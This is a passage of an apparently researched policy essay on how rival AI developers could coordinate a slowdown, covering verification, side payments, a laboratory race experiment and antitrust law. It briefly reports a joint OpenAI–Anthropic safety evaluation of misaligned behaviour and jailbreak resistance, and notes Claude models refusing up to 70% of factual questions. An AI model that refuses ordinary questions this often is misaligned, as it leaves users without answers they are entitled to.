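An auditor who visits every six months could miss a breach for up to six months. In the monthly example, that delay raises the required discount factor to about 0.91. An embedded evaluator might notice one within days, and could also test models before release and ask staff about training plans. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as the kind of evaluator that could shorten or remove the lag in their model.

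A rival can retaliate only if it learns of a breach. An evaluator that reports confidentially to the developer it evaluates improves that developer's safety work but does not deter cheating. To protect trade secrets, the evaluator could tell rivals only whether the developer had kept within the agreed limit.

Evaluators also need access to whatever the agreement covers. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it could not verify how well the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article adds that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the evaluators. An agreement that relied on such tests could fail to detect a breach, or detect one and impose no consequence.

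Evaluators may also lack a reliable test for dangerous capability levels. In Transformer's *Going in blind*, METR's Chris Painter said that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in". If so, an agreement that takes effect at a capability threshold is harder to enforce than one based on dates or computing power, even if evaluators have full access.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

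OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of mutual inspection in 2025. The results, which they published on 27 August, covered misaligned behaviour, instruction following, false statements and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025) describes the exercise as the first of its kind.

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

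Anthropic reported that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

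These results are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each knew its own models better than its rival's and had designed its tests with its own models in mind. The exercise was more useful for finding faults that the rival's own tests might have missed, and each company had a commercial reason to look for them.

Sharing access in this way gave away little, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to hand over trained parameters, training records or unreleased systems. The exercise therefore shows that close rivals can inspect each other's products, but not that they would share the information needed to verify a promise about pace.

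It also survived a commercial dispute. In late July, about four weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A written agreement could include the same exception, so that a business dispute does not end the inspections when trust is lowest.

### The September pledges so far

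In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give evaluators continuing access to their internal systems, which goes further than the cross-tests. If thezvi is right that evaluators lack some of the promised access, the companies have only partly kept their pledges.

METR's own records do not establish how much has changed. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a risk-assessment exercise that ran from August to October, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September, ten days after Amodei's pledge. However, the exercise began before the pledge, and METR's partnership evaluations with OpenAI date back to at least April 2025. Testing one model around its launch is also different from having a permanent place inside the company.

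Better evidence would list the systems and meetings open to evaluators, the requests each company refused, and what the evaluators may publish. Without these details, a rival cannot tell whether an evaluator would notice secret training within a week or only at the next launch.

### Promises that take effect together

An assurance contract binds its signatories only if enough others sign. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that holds back loses 4 but gives all five, itself included, a safety benefit of 2. No developer would hold back alone, because it would lose 4 and gain only 2. If all five held back, each would come out ahead by 10 − 4 = 6.

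Now suppose the five developers can sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Signing is safe, because a developer that signs while another refuses owes nothing. If the other four have signed, the last developer gets 6 by signing and nothing by refusing.

Any one developer can block a contract that all of them must sign. If the contract needs only four signatures, one refusal cannot stop it, but each developer has a reason to be the one that doesn't sign. That developer would receive a benefit of 8 without giving up the 4 that signing requires, and so would do better than if it had signed. The developers may therefore all wait for someone else to sign.

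In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the *dominant assurance contract*, in which a sponsor pays signers a bonus if too few parties sign. In the five-signature version, a bonus of 1 makes signing better than refusing even for a developer that expects the contract to fail. If everyone reasons this way, all sign and the sponsor pays nothing. A government or foundation could act as the sponsor, though the bonus would have to outweigh any commercial or political harm from signing.

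Matching pledges are simpler. Suppose each month of delay by one of two developers gives both a safety benefit of 3 but sets the delaying developer back 4. A developer that delays alone for a month loses 1, but if its rival also delays, each gains 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. One developer can therefore offer to delay for a single month and extend the delay only if its rival follows. It risks 1 at each step, whereas it would risk 6 by promising to delay for six months regardless.

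The matched promise has to be comparable to the original one. This is hard to judge for the evaluator pledges without an agreed definition of access. A developer can still break either kind of promise later, so both depend on detection and retaliation.

### Paying a developer to hold back

Some developers have more to gain from cheating than others. Suppose A would get 12 if it raced while B held back, 5 if both held back and 4 if both raced, while B's payoffs remain 10, 6 and 3. To keep the agreement, A needs a discount factor of at least (12 − 5)/(12 − 4), or 0.875, and B still needs 0.57. If both have a factor of 0.8, A will break the agreement.

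B can prevent this by paying 1 to A after every month in which A holds back. A then needs only (12 − 6)/(12 − 4), or 0.75, and B needs (10 − 5)/(10 − 3), or about 0.71, so both keep to the agreement. B has to pay after the month's restraint, because otherwise A could take the money and race.

Money works well as a side payment because B can stop paying. Technology is riskier because, once the agreement ends, A keeps what it has learned. Computing power falls in between. B can withdraw it, but until then A may use it to prepare for a race.

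Sharing profits directly reduces the temptation to cheat. In the earlier example of two developers with payoffs of 10, 6 and 3, if a developer that holds back while its rival races gets 1 and each hands the other 20% of its profits, cheating brings 8 + 0.2 = 8.2. The discount factor needed to sustain the agreement then falls from 0.57 to 0.42. At a share of about 44%, cheating is no longer profitable even for a month. A share that large would also give both developers less reason to compete for customers.

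In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's charter promise to help a rival project that was ahead could, in principle, prevent the last and most dangerous part of a race. The leader would have less reason to cut corners if its closest follower had promised to help. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to building AGI. When several developers are only months apart, each may also think it is the leader. The charter did not say what OpenAI would receive in return, so its investors and staff could lose a great deal if it kept the promise. A rival that expected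 them to resist would have little reason to rely on the promise.

### The Pigouvian Matchmaker

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a matchmaker that would find rival developers that could usefully share computing power, data or research results. It would charge them a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, a charge for harm caused to others, and the harm in this case is that sharing resources makes both developers faster.

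For example, suppose a deal is worth 10 to two developers together. Arranging it themselves would cost 12 in searching, legal work and checks on compliance, so they don't. If the matchmaker can arrange it for a fee of 4, each gains 3. They might use the matchmaker once and then deal directly, but in Kapelko's model the matchmaker would exclude them from later deals, and they would lose more than they had saved on the fee.

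The proposal builds on Tan's "suicide region", in which developers race even though they expect to lose by racing. Kapelko proves that this region disappears in finite time if deals continue and the research makes AI safer without advancing its capabilities too much. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens that time by only about 29%.

The result depends heavily on keeping capability research out of the fund. Some alignment work also makes models more powerful. If this leakage exceeds a critical level, no number of deals closes the region in time. In a stricter version of the model, too many deals make the problem worse if there is any leakage. Kapelko would fund only projects with a low measured correlation between their results and general capability, but acknowledges that researchers have no settled way to measure this for some kinds of work.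 The developers could also enter the region before it closes, especially after a sudden breakthrough.

Another difficulty is that the fee should equal the expected harm from the deal, but developers will pay no more than the deal is worth to them. If a deal worth 10 raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000, and the catastrophe would cost 1 million, the fee should be 100. The developers would refuse to pay it, so the fund would receive nothing. Such a deal should not go ahead, but this also means the scheme raises the least money when the danger is greatest. Kapelko assumes instead that the gains comfortably exceed any reasonable fee.

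The scheme also pays developers for cooperating rather than for slowing down. It could supplement an agreement on pace by funding safety research, but it would not replace one.

### How people behave in a laboratory race

Whether developers would respond to incentives as these models assume depends partly on human behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 players.

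In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, then saw the result. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

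The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted behaviour using a model of a population in which more successful strategies spread by imitation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates of Unsafe play that this model predicts at its main setting. The observed rates below start from the second round.

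| Maximum risk | Predicted strategy | Predicted Unsafe play | Observed Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Start Unsafe, then copy the rival | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Start Safe, then copy the rival | 1.9% | 56.4% |

People did not make the sharp switch to safety that the model predicts at 90%. The model fits better when it is set to allow much more random behaviour, but the researchers chose that setting after seeing the data, so the fit is weak support for the theory.

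The scoring may explain why a high maximum risk deterred so few players. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and averages about 99 points. A small amount of risk was therefore worth taking at every maximum risk level.

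Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% conditions, and their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% condition, which the researchers added later. But 69% of the players in that condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as nationality.

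The clearest pattern came from exploratory analysis. In one of the main regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. This fits the idea that players reward restraint and retaliate when a rival doesn't show it, although the analysis cannot prove that one choice caused the next.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

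Pham and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models, and their results give reason not to use models in place of people. In the first five rounds, the models played Unsafe between 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but it responded less strongly than people did to its rival's last move. A model can also make plausible choices without keeping track of the game. In a separate check, a smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

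The human experiment is also a limited guide to companies. A frontier developer decides through executives, boards and investors, with billions of dollars at stake. It can also talk to its rivals, while the players could not negotiate, sign anything or pay each other. The players saw every move immediately, so the experiment did not test the effect of a detection lag. Most importantly, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk and won, whereas a catastrophe caused by one developer could hurt every developer.

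The tendency to respond to a rival's latest move may carry over to companies, and researchers have also found it in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. If executives share that tendency, an early and visible act of restraint or an early breach has some chance of spreading. The exact rates of Unsafe play are weak evidence of how companies would behave. A more useful experiment would let players sign a conditional pledge, hide their moves for several rounds, or pay for an inspector, and compare how long restraint lasts under each condition.

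## What competition law lets the developers agree

Penalties for cheating and payments for restraint help keep an agreement in place, but cartels use them too. US courts have long distrusted rivals that agree to compete less, even for a good reason. Frontier developers therefore have to ask which promises competition law allows them to exchange.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law against cartels. Its first section prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would prohibit most business contracts, since a promise to supply one customer can prevent a sale to another. The Supreme Court has therefore long held that only unreasonable restraints are illegal. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that the agreement was unreasonable.

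Courts have two main ways of judging reasonableness, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in its guide to AI pacing agreements. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets, or impose "naked" limits on output, whose only purpose is to restrict production. For most other agreements, courts use the *rule of reason* and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A restriction that would be illegal *per se* on its own may be judged under the rule of reason if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it.

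Developers could not justify a joint slowdown merely by proving that the race between them is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because courts applying the rule of reason consider whether an agreement harms competition, not whether competition is good. Developers would have to show that their slowdown improved competition in some way, perhaps by letting customers compare the safety of rival models.

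A company that loses a private case pays three times the plaintiffs' losses. Violations can also be crimes, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and market division.

### When matching moves become an agreement

Copying a rival is lawful. If developer A delays a model, and B then delays its own because it no longer fears losing customers, the two have reached the better outcome of the stag hunt without agreeing on anything. Rivals often behave alike because they face the same circumstances, so the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs who point to similar behaviour must also allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

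An agreement does not have to be written or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight recipients and demanded new restrictions on how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors adopted substantially the same restrictions. There was no direct evidence that they had agreed with each other, but the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each knew that the plan depended on the others joining in.

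Competition law creates a difficulty for pacing because one sign of conspiracy is that a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. A costly pause fits that description, and so does any move in a stag hunt that makes sense only with assurance that the others will cooperate.

### Five kinds of cooperation

The table ranks five possible agreements from least to most risky under Section 1. The order is approximate, because the risk depends on each agreement's details and courts have not ruled on any of these agreements between AI developers.

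| Agreement | Likely test | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share data on vulnerabilities | Rule of reason | Revealing product plans along with the flaws |
| Use common test methods | Rule of reason | Designing tests to suit the members' own models |
| Adopt a common safety threshold | Probably rule of reason | Promising not to release a model that fails |
| Refuse certain uses together | Disputed | Using the refusal to force a customer's hand |
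| Limit release dates or development speed | Possibly illegal *per se* | Having no joint project that needs the limit |

Developers can share vulnerability data and still compete. If A tells B how attackers can get around a safeguard, B can fix its own model and go on selling it. However, the competition policy publication ProMarket argued that even Project Glasswing, whose partners planned to share sensitive security information, risked violating Section 1. AI Central's commentary *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that Glasswing also gave its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview. Simply exchanging warnings would not provide that commercial advantage, so the objection is stronger against Glasswing than against sharing data in general.

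Common test methods can help competition by making models easier for customers to compare. The risk is low if a developer may still sell a model that scores badly. The risk of a safety threshold depends largely on whether developers only publish which models pass or also promise not to sell those that fail. Such a promise would restrict releases directly, and whoever sets the threshold would influence when a competitor can launch.

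Who votes on the standard also matters. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law.

The closest precedent for a joint refusal of uses is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), which also involved a government customer. Lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their pay, and the Supreme Court held their boycott illegal *per se*. Developers that jointly refused surveillance work would not be seeking more money, so they might persuade a court to use the rule of reason instead. But a joint refusal can still harm customers, as it did the buyer in the earlier model when both sellers imposed the ban. Anthropic could lawfully refuse the Department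 of War's terms on its own, but a promise from OpenAI to refuse them too would have risked breaking competition law.

A lawyer could reasonably swap the third and fourth rows, because a ban on one use leaves the rest of the product on sale, while a binding threshold can keep a whole model off the market.

There is less disagreement about the last row. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output and would then be unlikely to accept any safety justification. It distinguishes a joint slowdown in capability development from joint investment in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

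Competitors can be sued for agreeing on how fast to innovate. In 1969 the US government accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. A court might be more sympathetic to AI developers who delayed products to make them safer, but they too would be competitors agreeing on how fast to innovate.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving the public more confidence in AI safety. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane,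 said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, and compared this work with safety cooperation in the airline industry.

The two executives may disagree less than it appears. Developers may be able to discuss tests and safeguards without a waiver, as Altman says, and still need one to agree on pace, as Amodei says.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) both enforce federal antitrust law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. An analysis on the legal website Mondaq quotes him and three other current and former officials.

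| Official | Position |
|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | Deeply sceptical of any exemption |
| Stanley Woodward, associate attorney general, who heads the DOJ's antitrust work | Existing law leaves room for safety coordination, and laboratories with concerns can have a meeting |
| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | Existing laws already cover dangerous or untested products, and AI is not exempt from them |
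| Jonathan Kanter, former head of the DOJ's antitrust division | Genuine cooperation on safety and security is already legal, so it needs no exemption |

None of the four endorsed an agreement between rivals to slow down. Kanter's assurance helps engineers who want to share information about attacks, but it leaves open whether he would regard a joint release date as genuine safety cooperation.

Woodward said on 17 September that no laboratory had asked to see him, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Both accounts could be accurate if the companies approached other officials or contacted the DOJ later. A broad exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, and Ferguson's objection applies more strongly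 to it.

Outside government, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) was harsher, calling the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert thought the *Professional Engineers* ruling might forbid regulators from balancing lost competition against safety, and worried that if they started, they would have to consider many other social goals too.

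An agency can promise not to sue, but its promise does not stop customers or state governments from suing. A full waiver would require a change in the law, which only Congress can make.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (under the name SpaceXAI) and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

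The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, so subscribers get less for their money. They seek triple damages and an order against joint limits on development speed, computing power or release dates. Under that order, each company could still decide on its own to slow down. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

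The case is unusual because the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) describes how they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

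They also trace the coordination back to July, when people in the industry described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The statement is probably the employees' letter. If so, it is weak evidence of an agreement between the companies themselves.

The defendants would probably argue that each company made its own decision. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but rivals are free to copy a safety practice, just as they are free to copy a product feature. Musk's endorsement committed him to nothing, and none of the public replies set a speed, a date or a limit on computing power. The defendants can therefore ask what they agreed to restrict.

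Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, since it confirms weeks of contact between three of the defendants. But he was describing work on AI risks, and discussing a standards body is different from deciding to slow down. The plaintiffs will probably need internal records to show that the talks went further. Under *Twombly*, they may have to persuade the judge that an agreement is plausible before they can demand those records.

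Proving a loss would be difficult too. The plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the products would have been without the alleged agreement, then separate the agreement's effect from that of pauses companies chose independently. OpenAI's August pause, for example, came before Amodei's essay.

xAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which would move its dispute to a private tribunal. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused to separate xAI from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November. There appears to have been no ruling by early December on whether the plaintiffs have a valid claim.

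In November, a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the nonprofits won, antitrust law would not prevent all five companies from stopping, because they would be following a court order rather than an agreement among themselves.

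### Legal routes that already exist

In an April 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the DOJ and FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software, without raising antitrust concerns. Congress went further in 2015 with a temporary law that exempted some of these exchanges. The 2014 statement is a good model for warnings about hackers who misuse AI. It does not cover prices, output or strategic plans, and Mondaq concludes that it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering an update.

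More general guidance would help, but in December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the agencies had issued in 2000. The agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines offered a "safety zone" to most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. AI Central reports a proposal to set the limit at 25% for joint research. Either limit would probably exclude a group containing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

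The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the DOJ and FTC in time, they also risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. Developers could use the law for a joint laboratory that studies alignment or designs safety tests. But it generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, except where the restriction is needed to protect shared secrets. It therefore would not cover a limit on each company's own capability research.

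The Act also limits damages against standards bodies that have open and balanced procedures and a right of appeal. The planned Standards Authority (SAFA) might qualify if outsiders had a real say in its decisions. However, this protection does not extend to the companies that take part in a standards body.

A company can describe a plan to the DOJ and request a business-review letter saying whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would reassure developers about federal enforcement, and a court might find its reasoning persuasive, but the department can change its mind and others can still sue. Developers must also submit a specific plan, so they would need to settle much of the text first. Neither agency appears to have issued a letter or new guidance on AI safety agreements by early December. The Chamber's experts were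 still discussing both as future possibilities on 17 November.

Congress could exempt a defined kind of agreement from antitrust law or impose the limit itself. The second option is simpler, because companies don't conspire merely by obeying the same law. Companies may generally lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to government since the 1960s.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closer to what Amodei wants. It gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved to meet a threat to national defence. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It might also cover a pacing agreement if officials accepted that uncontrolled AI was such a threat, but President Trump opposes a slowdown.

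Informal support from officials does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had knowingly gone along with their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord therefore does not legalise everything its signatories might agree at their meetings, although the administration would find it awkward to prosecute them for setting the standards it requested. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, still sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

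### Article 101 of the EU treaty

European law defines agreements more broadly and is more explicit about exceptions. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so rivals can break the law by knowingly cooperating instead of competing. Regulators do not have to prove a formal agreement, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes in discussing pricing software. Article 101 also specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to restrict competition on cleaner diesel technology.

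Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement between washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. The Commission counted the environmental benefit to society, a step with no clear equivalent in the *Professional Engineers* test. Developers could defend a common safety threshold in a similar way. A general speed limit would be harder to defend, because they would have to prove that nothing milder would work.

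Developers that sell worldwide need to satisfy both systems, so a US waiver would not settle the matter in Europe.

### How legal risk changes the bargaining

Suppose three developers would each gain 50 from a joint delay, and there is a 20% chance that subscribers will sue and prove a loss of 300. The court would triple the damages to 900. If each developer pays a third, its expected cost is 0.2 × 300 = 60, so none of them agrees to the delay. With ordinary damages, the expected cost would be only 20, and all three would agree. A developer may also have to pay more than a third, because a court can make one defendant pay the full amount and that defendant cannot force the others to contribute.

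Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate competition law, so a developer that signs one takes on legal risk without gaining any assurance that its rival will comply. Secrecy adds another risk. The DOJ offers leniency to the first member of a criminal cartel that confesses, so if it regarded a secret pact as criminal, each developer would have a reason to report it before the others did.

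Developers therefore have good reason to act publicly and alone. Anthropic can announce a delay and hope that OpenAI follows, without asking for a reply. It can also make a commitment that depends on what it sees rivals do. The clause about careful rivals in its safety policy works this way, because it requires evidence of their safeguards, not their consent. Telling a rival "We will delay for a month if you agree to do the same" is closer to an offer.

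Public statements are safer than a private contract but still carry legal risk. The *Buist* plaintiffs based their whole case on them. The FTC can also challenge an invitation to collude that nobody accepts, as it did in 2006 after the head of the advertising company Valassis used a call with investors to signal a plan for ending a price war. A precise pledge with dates and amounts of computing power is easier for rivals to verify and match, but it also looks more like an offer. Lawyers may therefore steer companies towards vague promises, which provide less assurance.

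Side payments are particularly risky. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to a drug company that had paid potential competitors to delay cheaper versions of its product. If OpenAI gave Anthropic computing power in return for delaying a release, a court could see the same kind of bargain, without the patent dispute that complicated *Actavis*. Payments for joint safety research would be easier to defend if they didn't require either company to delay a product.

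Punishing a developer that breaks a pacing agreement creates similar problems. If the others cut off its access to shared computing power, they could face a claim for organising a boycott, and the punishment would be evidence of an agreement. FINRA can punish its members because Congress created a system of private enforcement under government supervision. SAFA would have no such backing, so it would be safer for it to publish test results and let customers, insurers or regulators decide how to respond.

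Embedded evaluators can help if they keep each developer's commercial secrets separate. Each company can admit them without coordinating with its rivals, as Holland & Knight points out. But an evaluator that passed one developer's training plans to another could become a channel for the coordination that Section 1 forbids. According to Mayer Brown, two recent appeals court rulings on pricing software depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. This is another reason for evaluators to tell rivals only whether a company has kept its commitment.

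The major delays of 2026 were all formally unilateral, as this legal pressure would favour. But the pressure may not have been the main cause, since Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI had first paused training before the subscribers sued.
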